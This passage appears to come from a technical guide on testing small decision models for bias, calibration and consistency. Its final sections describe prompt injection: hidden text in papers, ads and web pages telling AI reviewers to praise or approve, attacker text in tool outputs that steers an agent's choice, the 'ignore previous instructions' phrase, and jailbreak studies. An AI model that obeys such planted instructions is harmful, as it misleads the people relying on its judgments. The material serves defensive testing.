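Hirundo says the bias comes from Qwen, not from the vendors' own data. Its figures suggest that later training matters too. Two models built on the same two-billion-parameter version of Qwen have gaps of 1.3 and 11.0 points, and those built on the 27-billion-parameter version range from 10.1 to 23.1. Hirundo chose the pairs and announced its patches in the same post, so it has an interest in finding a large gap. Others can check the results because it has published the pairs, though nobody seems to have done so yet.

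Independent studies support the general idea but not the specific numbers. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) found that newer Qwen models rarely refuse politically sensitive questions but slant their answers towards the official line, so a test that counts refusals would miss this bias. *Exporting Ideologies via AI* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025) found that some Chinese models kept Chinese political positions after Japanese companies retrained them.

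The problem isn't limited to Chinese developers. In *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, Ko (2026) tested models on the statement that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China. A model from the US company Nvidia gave "yes" a probability of 0.06 when the statement was in the traditional characters used in Taiwan and 0.91 when it was in the simplified characters used in mainland China. Similar statements about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea showed no such gap. Nvidia had disclosed that it tested for bias only in English. Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament, so he isn't neutral either. The Nvidia model is also much larger than those in most pipelines, but Ko cites work by Hsiao in which the same change of characters moved the answers of commercial decision models towards Beijing's position.

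Ordinary business text may rarely trigger refusals. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), eight models from Chinese providers refused 18 of 23,736 questions, or 0.08%. One trigger was a Ralph Lauren annual report that mentioned disruption from protests in Hong Kong. Kimi K2.6 refused 20 questions through its developer's own service but none of the same questions through an intermediary, so the test has to access the model the same way the pipeline does.

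Testing only the base model can miss bias in the finished one, because fine-tuning can add bias as well as preserve it. When Havinga asked models to guess whether a girl, a boy or a non-binary child had written a phrase with no hint of gender, clef-flash chose "girl" 85% of the time, while its Qwen base model did so 51% of the time.

### What Amsterdam found when it tested Smart Check

Amsterdam's Smart Check was a simple model that the city tested far more thoroughly than most. It scored welfare applications to decide which needed investigation, using 15 facts such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits, but not nationality, sex or age. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. Staff checked each flagged application before a full investigation, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, so the model was not fully unattended. But an unfounded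 investigation can still delay payments or bring officials to a person's home.

Lighthouse Reports published these results for the first version of the model.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 66.7% |

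The model produced worse results on false positives for non-Dutch applicants, but its flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong. This conflict between the measures is expected because about 47% of Dutch and 60% of non-Dutch applications in this data needed investigation. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

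The city found the bias by having investigators recheck the applications that the model had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one to be flagged wrongly, and men were 14% more likely than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, who made more of these mistakes with women and Dutch nationals.

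To correct the model, the city gave less weight in the training data to non-Western applicants whose applications had needed investigation, and more weight to Western ones. The gap in wrongly flagged applicants almost disappeared. But the gap in precision grew, and so did the gap between parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined.

In 2023 the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications, and the bias came back in the opposite direction. The model was 22% more likely to flag women wrongly than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others. It also flagged more people than caseworkers had, although the aim was to investigate fewer. Lighthouse Reports suggests the threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on welfare.

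The city gives a more favourable account on its research site, openresearch.amsterdam. It says the model seemed to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and it calls the bias analysis inconclusive. That last point is plausible because the pilot was small. Distinguishing a false positive rate of 10% for men from one of 12.2% for women would take about 3,200 people of each sex, and the pilot had perhaps 800. Some of the reversal may have been due to chance.

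The alderman in charge stopped the project in November 2023 because the city couldn't rule out discrimination. By then the city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The caseworkers took over again, with the biases the city had measured in their decisions.

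## Testing whether probabilities and answers can be trusted

A threshold based on costs works only if the model is well calibrated. A listing's score should also not depend on the order of the answer options.

Calibration tests compare the model's probabilities with the right answers, so they need labelled items. Consistency tests change something that shouldn't matter and count how many answers change. They don't need labels, so they can be large. At Luna's price, sending eight versions of each of 3,000 messages, at 500 tokens per version, costs $1.20 in total.

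### Measuring calibration

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by their stated probability. In each bin it takes the gap between the average probability and the share of right answers, and it then averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, n is the total number of answers, acc_b is the share of correct answers in the bin, and conf_b is the average stated probability in the bin.

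Suppose a model sends ten tickets to teams, with these results:

| Probability of the chosen team | Tickets | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15, so the stated probabilities are off by 15 percentage points on average. The model is overconfident in both bins.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

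Brier = (1/n) × Σ (p_i − y_i)²

In the example, the four right answers at 0.9 add 0.01 each, and the wrong one adds 0.81. The two right answers at 0.6 add 0.16 each, and the three wrong ones add 0.36 each. The sum is 2.25, which divided by ten answers gives a score of 0.225. Lower scores are better, and a model that always assigns a probability of 0.5 scores 0.25. Some researchers add up the squared differences for every option, which doubles the score on a two-option question, so only scores from the same formula are comparable.

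A tester should report both ECE and the Brier score, because a model can have a perfect ECE even when its probabilities can't separate good answers from bad ones. For example, a model that gives 0.6 to all ten tickets and gets six right has an ECE of zero. Its Brier score is 0.24, slightly worse than the overconfident model's.

Chance also produces gaps in a small test. A perfectly calibrated model that stated the same ten probabilities would have an average ECE of about 0.14, so the 0.15 above is not evidence of bad calibration. In *Typedbench*, Sharma, Duncan and colleagues (2026) calculate this average, the noise floor, by keeping the model's stated probabilities and randomly drawing outcomes from them 200 times. They then divide the measured ECE by the noise floor. The ratio for a well-calibrated model is about 1, though chance can raise it to about 1.5.

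The TypedBench benchmark uses generated tickets, emails and log entries whose right answers follow from a stated rule. Almost every model exceeded the noise floor on almost every question, often several times over. Jev was too cautious on all the main questions, meaning it was right more often than its probabilities implied. Laya was mostly overconfident on the questions it got wrong.

### Delaunay's audit of seven open models

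Results on other tasks are better. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) audited seven open decision models with 0.4 to 27 billion parameters on five benchmarks of 300 items each. One tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, and a second tests the same skill on sentences with grammatical traps. The other three cover invented emergency patients, planted rules and prompt injection. All the models ran on one consumer graphics card in Ollama, a program for running open models locally.

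On the plain sentence pairs, the seven models were right 87% to 96% of the time, with an ECE between 0.024 and 0.071. The models with at least four billion parameters sorted 97% to 100% of the patients correctly and were, if anything, too cautious. Hosted models can also do well. In *OmniDecisionBench* (2026), which includes images, Jev 1.14 had an average ECE of 0.045 across categories and an average accuracy of 80% over 42 datasets.

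Delaunay also checked whether special training for decisions helps. Tev1-4B is a decision model built on Qwen3.5-4B, so Delaunay put the same questions to Qwen directly and read off the probability of each answer letter. Tev1-4B was right on 93.3% of the plain sentence pairs and Qwen on 86.7%. With traps, the figures were 93.3% and 89.0%, and on the patients, 98.0% and 95.0%. The last gap is only nine patients, but Tev1-4B was more accurate in all three comparisons and about as fast as Qwen.

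Repeated calls with the same input returned bit-for-bit identical outputs. A deployer who runs a model locally can therefore reproduce any decision, as long as the model and the software around it stay the same.

The smallest models did badly on the trap questions. For example, "If the payment failed, the customer called" does not imply "The payment failed", although it contains those exact words. On 86 traps of this kind, Laya was right 16% of the time and Tev1-0.8B 21%, while the models with three billion parameters or more that Delaunay tested got between 73% and 95%. Laya had been the most accurate of all seven models on the plain pairs, so a deployer who tested it only on ordinary sentences would have missed this weakness. Customers often write conditional sentences, and a router that misreads "if my card was charged twice, I want a refund" will open a case about a double charge that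 may never have happened.

### The "confidence" field

Many decision models return a number called "confidence" next to the probabilities, and it looks like a second opinion. Delaunay found that Ollama calculates it from the probabilities alone. For K options, the formula is

confidence = (highest probability − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K).

This rescales the highest probability so that an even split gives 0 and certainty gives 1. It adds no information and isn't the chance that the answer is right. A cutoff of 0.8 on this field corresponds to a highest probability of 0.9 with two options but 0.82 with ten. Imperatrice and colleagues give an equivalent formula for Jev's choice questions.

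An earlier version of Ollama calculated confidence with a different formula, based on how evenly the probability is spread over all the options. For probabilities of 0.896, 0.061 and 0.043, the old version gives a confidence of 0.63 and the new one 0.84. A pipeline that sends every item with a confidence below 0.8 to a person would have stopped sending this one after a minor software update, although the model hadn't changed.

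The confidence field also misleads when a pipeline merges options. Suppose a model gives 0.40 to "approve" and 0.30 to each of two reasons for rejecting. The pipeline adds the probabilities of the two reasons and rejects with a probability of 0.60, but the confidence is 0.10 because it was calculated before the merger. Setting cutoffs on the probabilities and ignoring the field is simpler.

### How a good average hides bad calibration

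A model can be well calibrated overall and badly calibrated for one group of inputs. Suppose it answers 1,000 tickets, assigns each answer a probability of 0.8, and gets 800 right. Its overall expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. If 900 of the tickets are in English and it gets 738 of those right, its accuracy in English is 82%. The other 100 tickets are in Portuguese, and it gets 62 of those right. Its error rate in Portuguese is therefore 38%, almost twice the 20% implied by its probabilities, and the overall ECE does not reveal this.

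Good overall calibration can also hide failures on particular types of content. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite Liu's study of security decisions, where the hidden failures were concentrated in particular groups of attacks.

Easy answers can also make the average calibration error misleadingly low. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, Munot (2026) asked Jev, Liquid AI's d1 and GPT-6 Luna a separate yes/no question about each option in a list. The ECE was 3 to 9 percentage points, but between 46% and 78% of the answers had a probability below 0.1, and nearly all of those concerned wrong options. Without those answers, the ECE rose to between 8 and 18 points. Most pipelines act on scores somewhere in the middle, so the deployer should check calibration near the threshold as well as overall.

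Calibration is also weaker on unfamiliar inputs. Tev1-0.8B's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.037 on Delaunay's plain sentence pairs and 0.189 on the trap questions. *Beyond Ranking* (2026) compared decision models with the human assessors who grade search results for TREC, a long-running evaluation of search systems. No model's original probabilities, including Jev's, were calibrated against the assessors' grades.

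Sharma and colleagues tested tickets that lacked a necessary fact. Their priority rule adds a point for important customers, so when they removed the line giving the customer's status, two priority levels fitted equally well. A calibrated model would have split its probability between them, as the three Kev models did, but Jev put 0.89 on one level. Jev's confidence was too low on complete tickets and far too high on incomplete ones, and no single correction can fix both.

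### Whether the probabilities improve decisions

A deployer should also compare the model with a rule that ignores the input. *Typed Decision Probabilities Can Fail Silently* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for 13 decision models, using questions with exact answers. In one, a bag holds 12 red, 5 green, 2 blue and 1 yellow tokens, so the probability of drawing red is 12/20, or 0.6. At a threshold of 0.5, a model that outputs 0.4 makes the wrong decision.

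Other texts give the star ratings of a product, or the point in a chat at which customers first became angry.

A rule that ignores the text and gives every option the same probability got 13.9% of the decisions wrong across all three kinds of text and thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. On the same texts, Luna got only 0.1% wrong when asked yes/no questions, such as "Is the drawn token red?", but 16.5%, more than the rule, when asked to choose from a list of options, such as the four colours or the five star ratings. Three of the 13 models did worse than the rule with both types of question. These error rates won't carry over to complaints or listings, because calculating probabilities from stated counts is not a typical business task, but a deployer can make the same comparison.

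Acting on probabilities can also give worse results than acting on the top answer. TypedBench's phishing test penalized a missed attack as much as 20 false alarms, so the usual formula flags any email with a phishing probability above 1/21, or 4.8%. Jev gave nearly all legitimate emails a higher probability than that, and the rule flagged 498 of 500 emails. On ticket priority, where the penalty for ranking a ticket too low was twice that for ranking it too high, choosing the answer with the lowest expected penalty raised Jev's total penalty from 1,080 to 2,300 per 10,000 tickets. The same method lowered the total for Kev-4B, a weaker model, from 8,980 to 5,000.

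Labelled examples can correct much of this miscalibration. The most common method, temperature scaling, divides the log-odds of each probability, ln(p/(1 − p)), by a constant T. With T = 2, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.75. A T below 1 corrects an underconfident model by moving its probabilities further from 0.5. Zhou and colleagues fitted T on half of a set of sentence pairs, each judged by 100 people, and tested it on the other half. The scaling brought all 13 models closer to the human judgments and lowered the average error from 0.201 to 0.163.

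They also tried replacing a model's choice probabilities with rescaled answers to separate yes/no questions, which requires no labels. This helped ten models on the bags of tokens but made five of them worse on the human judgments. Deployers therefore seem to need labels from their own task.

Recalibration doesn't make a model more accurate. Temperature scaling cut Tev1-0.8B's ECE on the trap questions from 0.189 to 0.037, which means its probabilities matched its accuracy more closely, but the model still got only 68% of those questions right.

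### Reordering the options

To test for order effects, the tester sends the same question again with the options reversed or shuffled. In Delaunay's audit, this changed 9.8% of Tev1-0.8B's answers, 2.9% of Tev1-4B's, and at most 1.3% for each of the other four models in that part of the audit. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite a study by Li in which an open model changed 30% of its answers when the options were reversed.

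Imperatrice and colleagues, at Bocconi University, found a question on which the order of the options strongly affected Jev's answer, although the order of the answers had not affected its performance on exam questions. Jev had to choose between two equally expensive programmes, one that eliminated a single risk completely and one that prevented more harm in total. It chose the one that prevented more harm in 99.6% of 250 responses when that programme was listed second, and in 65.6% when it was listed first.

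The probabilities moved much less than the answers. The average probability for the programme that prevented more harm fell from 66.8% to 53.0%, close enough to an even split for small variations between responses to decide the answer. A pipeline that sends close decisions to a person would have caught most of these cases.

However, models can give very different probabilities to equally correct options. Munot gave three models lists of five identical copies of one correct option, so each copy should have received 0.2. The average gap between the highest and lowest copy was 17 to 26 points for Jev and 37 to 79 points for d1 and Luna. Those two models chose the first copy in 76% to 98% of their answers. When a list contained several different correct options, the highest-scoring option received 55 to 74 points more than the lowest. Developers should therefore make options mutually exclusive,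 because a low probability may mean only that another option was also correct.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite a finding by Azizi and colleagues that open models follow an option's name even when its written definition contradicts it. A developer who calls a queue "urgent" and defines it as "all enterprise customers" should expect the model to send urgent messages there.

### Rewording the question

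TypedBench tests each model on several friendly wordings of the same rule. On ticket priority, Jev's accuracy varied by 24 percentage points across wordings, and the Kev models' by 12 to 18. The accuracy gap between the two larger Kev models was about half of Jev's range, so the choice of wording can matter more than the choice of model. Reversing a question can also lower accuracy. Jev lost 23 percentage points on phishing emails when the question became "Is it safe to treat this message as genuine?"

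Vague wording caused a different problem in Delaunay's audit. When asked "Does the patient require immediate care?", the larger models answered yes for nearly all the life-threatening cases and most of the urgent but stable ones. The answer key counted only life-threatening cases, so several models scored exactly 66.7%, even though the question can reasonably be read to include urgent but stable cases.

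Delaunay then reworded the question to say that urgent and non-urgent patients did not count. Accuracy rose by 15 to 25 points in the five larger models that answered both versions, and the false alarms on urgent patients disappeared. But Tev1-4B still made 34 errors in 300, an accuracy of 88.7%. It had never flagged a non-urgent patient under the old wording, so the errors were presumably missed emergencies, about a third of the 100 in the test. Because a clearer question can reduce one kind of error while increasing the other, the deployer has to count both after every change of wording.

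### Asking questions singly and together

Vendors encourage developers to put several questions in one request because it saves money. To test whether the questions influence each other, Delaunay sent a choice question and a yes/no question about each of 900 inputs, first separately and then together. Putting them together changed 15.2% of Nimble-9B's choice answers and 13.7% of Clef-27B's yes/no answers. The four smallest models' answers hardly changed.

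The content of the extra question caused the changes in answers, not the length of the request. When Delaunay paired the main question with "Is the text written in English?", only 0.4% of Nimble-9B's choice answers changed. A tester should therefore use the questions that will actually share a request.

Many models give nearly the same answers when other questions are added to a request. Sharma and colleagues added up to 20 questions to requests for Jev, Laya and Kev. The models' choice of queue for each ticket stayed the same, and at most 3% of their priority answers changed. The result can also depend on the server software. Tev1-0.8B changed many of its yes/no answers under an earlier version of Ollama but stopped doing so after an update.

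### Adding irrelevant facts and typing errors

Imperatrice and colleagues, who also ran the car-price test, asked Jev to recommend a sentence of three to nine months for a shoplifter. Before the facts of the case, they mentioned in the prompt that somebody had rolled two dice and gave the sum. The average sentence was 6.34 months when the sum was 2 and 6.81 months, about two weeks longer, when it was 12. The average fell slightly between sums of 2 and 4 before rising.

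The dice affected people more in the German experiment that inspired this one: legal professionals' sentences differed by about two and a half months between sums of 3 and 9, compared with 0.3 months for Jev. Jev's confidence was also low, at most 18%, so a sensible cutoff would have sent all these cases to a person. Still, a two-week effect from a dice roll is serious in a prison sentence, and real requests contain many incidental numbers.

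An irrelevant fact can change a model's probability for an answer without changing which answer it gives. Jev chose not to invest more money in a bad project in all 2,000 responses, but mentioning money already spent raised the probability of investing from about 1% to 6% or 7%. If a pipeline acts automatically when the probability is at least 80%, a drop from 83% to 77% changes what happens to the customer even though the top answer is the same, so the test should count the pipeline's actions.

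Delaunay added a neutral sentence to 450 inputs, which changed 2% to 7% of the answers, depending on the model, and lowered accuracy by at most about three points. Typing errors had a larger effect. When a fifth of the longer words contained errors, 16.0% of Tev1-0.8B's answers and 6.0% of Nimble-9B's changed, and accuracy fell by 3 to 11 points. Few customers type that badly, so a test with errors in 5% of words is more realistic, with 20% as a stress test. Text in capitals is worth testing separately because angry customers sometimes write that way. In TypedBench, both versions of Laya lost a large share of their accuracy at choosing queues when the text was in capitals.

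### Answers that contradict each other

The probabilities a model gives for related statements should be consistent. For example, the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked ten related questions about each of 160 texts, each with exactly one of three possible labels. For Jev, the sum of the probabilities of "the label is X" and "the label is not X" differed from 1 by 0.064 on average. Random variation between repeated requests accounted for only about 0.013 of this.

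Jev was much more consistent than Qwen3.8-27B, a general language model. Qwen's average miss was 0.293 when the researchers read the probabilities from its first word and 0.122 when they asked it to write them down. With the first method, Qwen rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. Jev contradicted itself in 32 pairs, nearly always by accepting both.

Jev's errors add up when there are more options. When it answered a separate yes/no question about each of the three labels, its probabilities summed to 1.14 on average, so a developer can't treat them as shares of a whole. Its probability for the same label also differed by an average of 0.09 between yes/no and choice questions, so a threshold chosen for one type of question won't suit the other.

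Adding up the probabilities a model gives to mutually exclusive options can reveal errors without any labels. If the probabilities of four such options add up to 1.3, they are wrong by at least 0.3/4 = 0.075 on average. A sum of 1 doesn't show that the probabilities are right, because a model that gives 0.25 to every option always has that sum, even if it can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

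Another rule of probability is that two things together can't be more likely than either one alone. In the textbook test, people read a description of a woman and often judge it more likely that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. Imperatrice and colleagues gave Jev the original version 500 times, and it was right every time. When they changed the person and the job, it was wrong all 500 times, with an average confidence of about 95%.

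A follow-up test collected 15,000 responses across 30 new scenarios, and Jev broke the rule in 54% of them, slightly worse than choosing at random. The large number of responses is a little misleading, because each scenario accounts for 500 near-identical requests, and repeating a request measures only how consistently the model answers it. Jev was always right on eleven scenarios and always wrong on nine. On two others, it went from always wrong to always right when the options swapped places.

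The textbook result may reflect familiarity with a famous problem, although the experiment can't prove it. In another part of the study, Jev also answered all nine trick questions correctly every time, including three that the researchers adapted. For a deployer, the practical danger is a list with overlapping options, such as "billing problem" and "billing problem after a cancellation".

### Decision models as judges

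Companies also use decision models to judge which of two texts is better, such as two drafts of a reply. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) gave eight decision models pairs of answers in which one was known to be better, then added cues that shouldn't affect the verdict. They counted a bias when a model reacted wrongly to clearly more than 5 in 100 prompts, after subtracting the verdicts that changed when the same prompt was repeated.

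Each of the eight models was biased in three to eight of the twelve tests. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Some of that drop may be justified, because both answers in these pairs were correct and the better one was only clearer, an advantage the rewriting may have reduced. All eight models also changed verdicts when the order of the answers was reversed, which the general language models of 2026 hardly did. None was biased by an irrelevant note, such as one about loving pasta.

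Perplexity's decision model was among the best calibrated on everyday questions, but that did not protect it from being swayed. After reading a note that most people preferred the worse answer, it changed 26 of 100 verdicts, beyond chance, while the Qwen model it was built on changed 6. A calibration test covers only the inputs in its test set, and this one contained no such notes.

The decision models cost about a thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 language models and were about as accurate on the original pairs. Six of the eight gave the same verdict more than 99.7% of the time when asked again. The decision models are cheap enough for a deployer to ask every question in both orders and average the probabilities. This removes the position bias, and it changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points.

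Hosted models don't always stay this steady over time. Zhou and colleagues asked nine of them the same questions again about 11 days later, under unchanged model names. Most gave nearly the same answers, but 6.5% of the threshold decisions changed for Liquid AI's d1-ultra. That model was at first more accurate on yes/no questions than on choice questions, but this reversed in one of two later runs.

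### A pass or fail table

No standard sets limits for these tests. The limits below are reasonable starting points for a pipeline whose mistakes are easy to correct, but an employer who screens applicants should set stricter ones. For the consistency tests, 3,000 real inputs are enough to measure a 1% change rate to within about 0.4 percentage points. "Decisions changed" means changes in what the pipeline does, minus those that occur when the tester sends the same input twice.

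| Test | Pass | If the model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration on labelled items | ECE at most 1.5 times the noise floor | Recalibrate on half the items and test on the other half |
| Calibration by language, content type and score range | Same limit in every group and near the threshold | Recalibrate for that group, or send it to a person |
| Comparison with a rule that ignores the input | Clearly lower cost of errors | Do not use the model for this decision |
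| Same input sent twice | At most 0.5% of decisions changed | Send close calls to a person |
| Options in another order | At most 1% of decisions changed | Ask in both orders and average |
| Five rewordings of the question | Accuracy within 3 points | State what counts and what doesn't, then retest both kinds of error |
| Questions asked singly and together | At most 1% of decisions changed | Send important questions separately |
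| Irrelevant sentence or number added | At most 2% of decisions changed | Remove unneeded text before the model sees it |
| Typing errors in 5% of words, and text in capitals | Accuracy falls by at most 2 points | Normalise the text, or use a larger model |
| Statement and its negation | Sum between 0.9 and 1.1 in 95% of pairs | Use one form only, with its own threshold |
| Conditional sentences and other known traps | Same error limits as for ordinary inputs | Use a larger model |

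## Testing against inputs written to mislead the model

Many people who send text to an automated classifier want a particular answer, whether or not it is right. Spammers want their messages delivered, dishonest sellers want their listings to stay up, job applicants want to be shortlisted, and authors want good reviews from journals and conferences that use AI to review papers. Testing a model with random typos and harmless rewording doesn't show how it handles text from people who are trying to mislead it.

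High volume helps these people because they can keep trying. A seller whose listing disappears can reword it and post it again, and nobody notices the pattern because nobody reads the listings. If each version has a chance p of passing, the chance that at least one of k versions passes is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

The listings filter misses 5% of violations, so a seller who posts 20 versions of a prohibited listing would have a 64% chance of getting at least one through if the results were independent. In practice they aren't. All 20 may fail because the filter detects the product in every version, but a seller who learns from each result can do better than 64%, and can then reuse the successful wording in a thousand other listings.

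Attackers can also test their inputs where the deployer can't see them. Anyone who guesses that a marketplace uses Luna can run thousands of trial listings through the model for less than a dollar. If the model is open, they can download the weights and try as many listings as they like.

An attacker can change an item's wording, hide instructions in it, or tamper with the model before the deployer installs it. Changing the wording takes the least skill. A seller of counterfeits can misspell the brand or describe the goods so vaguely that only buyers understand. Even random typing errors changed some answers in Delaunay's audit, and an attacker can choose errors that change the answer.

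### Instructions hidden in documents

A pipeline usually extracts all the text from a document, including text that no human reader would see, such as white text on a white page, tiny print and metadata. An author can use this hidden text to address the model directly.

The best-documented case comes from scientific publishing. Lin (2025), *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found 18 papers on the preprint server arXiv with hidden text that told AI reviewers to be positive or recommend acceptance. One author planned to withdraw their paper, while another defended the hidden text as a trap for reviewers who break the rules by using AI. Lin doubts this defence because the instructions consistently favoured the authors.

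The hidden instructions may not have worked. *Publish to Perish* (2025) added one to two rejected papers and had GPT-4o review them, repeating the test five times. The reviews still included weaknesses, which the instruction had said to leave out, and GPT-4o's reviews were very positive even without the hidden text.

Organisers of ICML, a large machine learning conference, then used hidden text to catch reviewers who had agreed not to use AI but did. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that every submitted PDF contained a hidden instruction to include two phrases in the review, drawn at random from a list of 170,000. In tests before the deadline, most frontier models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. The organisers caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, and rejected 497 papers linked to the reviewers who wrote them. NeurIPS,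 another large conference, also hid prompts in papers, and one researcher called this a "poor mechanism" in The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences' use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*.

One likely reason the results differ is that leaving out the weaknesses conflicts with writing an honest review, while adding two phrases doesn't. A deployer should therefore measure how often hidden text changes the decision, because a model may obey harmless hidden requests and still give the right label.

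Scammers have also tried to mislead models that check advertisements. *Fooling AI Agents* (2026), by Unit 42, the research arm of a security company, describes a page selling fake "military glasses" whose hidden text claimed that a compliance team had already approved the advertisement. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such text fooled an ad checker in actual use.

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two smaller sources, and confirmed 15,387 instructions aimed at AI systems. Many were defensive, such as orders not to reuse the site's content. Another 1,040 promoted a product or other content, 502 demanded positive reviews and 48 promoted a job candidate. The last number is small, but applicants normally send their CVs to employers, where a web search can't find them.

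The researchers then had 13 models summarise pages containing 100 of these instructions, each in four formats. Models with up to eight billion parameters followed the instruction in 4.2% of runs, compared with 0.6% for closed models such as GPT-5.4. The rate for small models rose to 8.0% when the page was in plain text, probably because removing the formatting also removed the signs that the text was hidden. Only three of the models were small, so these rates are rough, but they are a good reason to test with documents in the format the pipeline uses.

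### Hidden instructions and decision models

A decision model can't follow an order to write something, but hidden text can still change its choice. *Decision Hijacking* (Wu and Lim, 2026) tested Jev on 510 cases. In each, Jev received a user's request and a tool's output containing an attacker's text, then had to choose an AI agent's next step from three options, one of which served the attacker.

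Jev chose the attacker's option in 9 cases, or 1.8%. When the text also told the model to ignore its previous instructions, which makes some attacks on chat models stronger, the number fell to zero. Attacks copied from a chat benchmark can therefore make a decision model look safer than it is.

A program then rewrote each attack up to 24 times, keeping the changes that raised the probability of the attacker's option. This doubled the number of successes to 18, or 3.5%, and most of the gain came in the first eight tries. This method was weak because the program could only combine a few prepared phrases into 72 versions. Delaunay cites another attack, S1-Evo, that could systematically flip the decisions of such models inside AI agents.

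The overall rate also combines cases with very different results. Fourteen of the 18 successes involved the same goal, sending out the emergency services. This table groups the cases by how strongly Jev preferred the safe option before the rewriting began.

| Jev's initial preference for the safe option | Attacker wrote a small part of the text | Attacker wrote most of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Weak or none (a lead of at most 0.1) | 12 of 12 succeeded | 1 of 1 succeeded |
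| Clear | 1 of 468 succeeded | 4 of 29 succeeded |

The right-hand column is closer to most moderation and screening, where the person being assessed writes the whole text, such as a seller's listing or an applicant's CV. Four successes in 29 is about 14%, but the sample is too small for a reliable estimate. Jev chose the attacker's option with a confidence of 0.7 or more in only one of the 510 cases, so a pipeline that sends answers below that threshold to a person would have caught nearly all of these attacks.

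A wrong label can also leave a deployer worse off than having no model. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) discusses software that searches computer systems for security flaws and uses a decision model to assess its findings. A hostile system could return text that makes the model assign a low probability to a real flaw, and the report would then omit a flaw it would have included without the model.

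### Using a model to detect attacks

Some deployers put a second model in front of the first to look for prompt injections. Delaunay tested this with 150 attacks and 150 harmless queries. Half the attacks were meant to extract a secret and half to take over the model's instructions. Half the harmless queries contained suspicious words such as "password".

| Model | Attacks detected at a threshold of 0.5 | Harmless queries flagged | Attacks detected with the threshold set for 1% false alarms |
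|---|---|---|---|
| Laya (0.4B) | 61% | 1.3% | 61% |
| Tev1-0.8B | 11% | 0.7% | 23% |
| d1-3B | 57% | 0% | 81% |
| Tev1-4B | 73% | 0% | 96% |
| Nimble-9B | 73% | 0% | 79% |
| Clef-Flash-9B | 82% | 0% | 99% |
| Clef-27B | 96% | 0% | 99% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, immediate answer | 52% | 0% | 95% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, reasoning first | 55% | 0% | 55% |
| Gemma4-8B, immediate answer | 67% | 0% | 97% |
| Gemma4-8B, reasoning first | 83% | 0% | 87% |

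The default threshold was too high for most of these models. Lowering it raised Tev1-4B's score from 73% to 96%, and the two general models did about as well with a threshold set for each. Tev1-0.8B would be a poor guard at either threshold.

The measured false alarm rates are uncertain, even where they are zero. By the rule of three, no false alarms in 150 harmless queries is compatible with a true rate as high as 2%, or 20,000 false alarms per million harmless messages. The 1% threshold depends on only one or two borderline queries, so it may not hold on new data. Even a false alarm rate of exactly 1% would be too high for many pipelines, because attacks are rare and false alarms would far outnumber them.

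Reasoning made one guard worse. Qwen3.5-4B could write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning before answering, and it reached that limit without answering on 59 of the 150 attacks but only 4 of the harmless queries. The test counted an unfinished answer as "harmless", so the guard let those 59 attacks through. When it did answer, it was right 96.6% of the time.

Counting unfinished answers as attacks would have raised the model's detection rate from 55% to 95% but would have added 4 false alarms. An attacker could also write text that makes a guard reason for longer, so a test should include inputs that use up the reasoning budget. Gemma never used up its budget, but with reasoning it needed at least nine seconds for a typical query, which is too slow for most high-volume pipelines.

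### Jailbreak studies of small models

A jailbreak rate is the share of jailbreak attempts that succeed. It matters for a model that drafts replies to customers, because a stranger controls the incoming message and the company's name appears on the reply. A model that returns only labels can't give instructions for making a weapon, whatever the prompt contains, so the rate matters little for it. Such a model fails by choosing the wrong label, which a jailbreak rate doesn't measure.

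Many earlier small models were weak at refusing harmful requests. In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried eight attack methods on 63 models with up to seven billion parameters. For 30 of the models, the attacks worked more than 40% of the time on average. Twenty-four models complied with more than half of the harmful requests even when the requests were not disguised.

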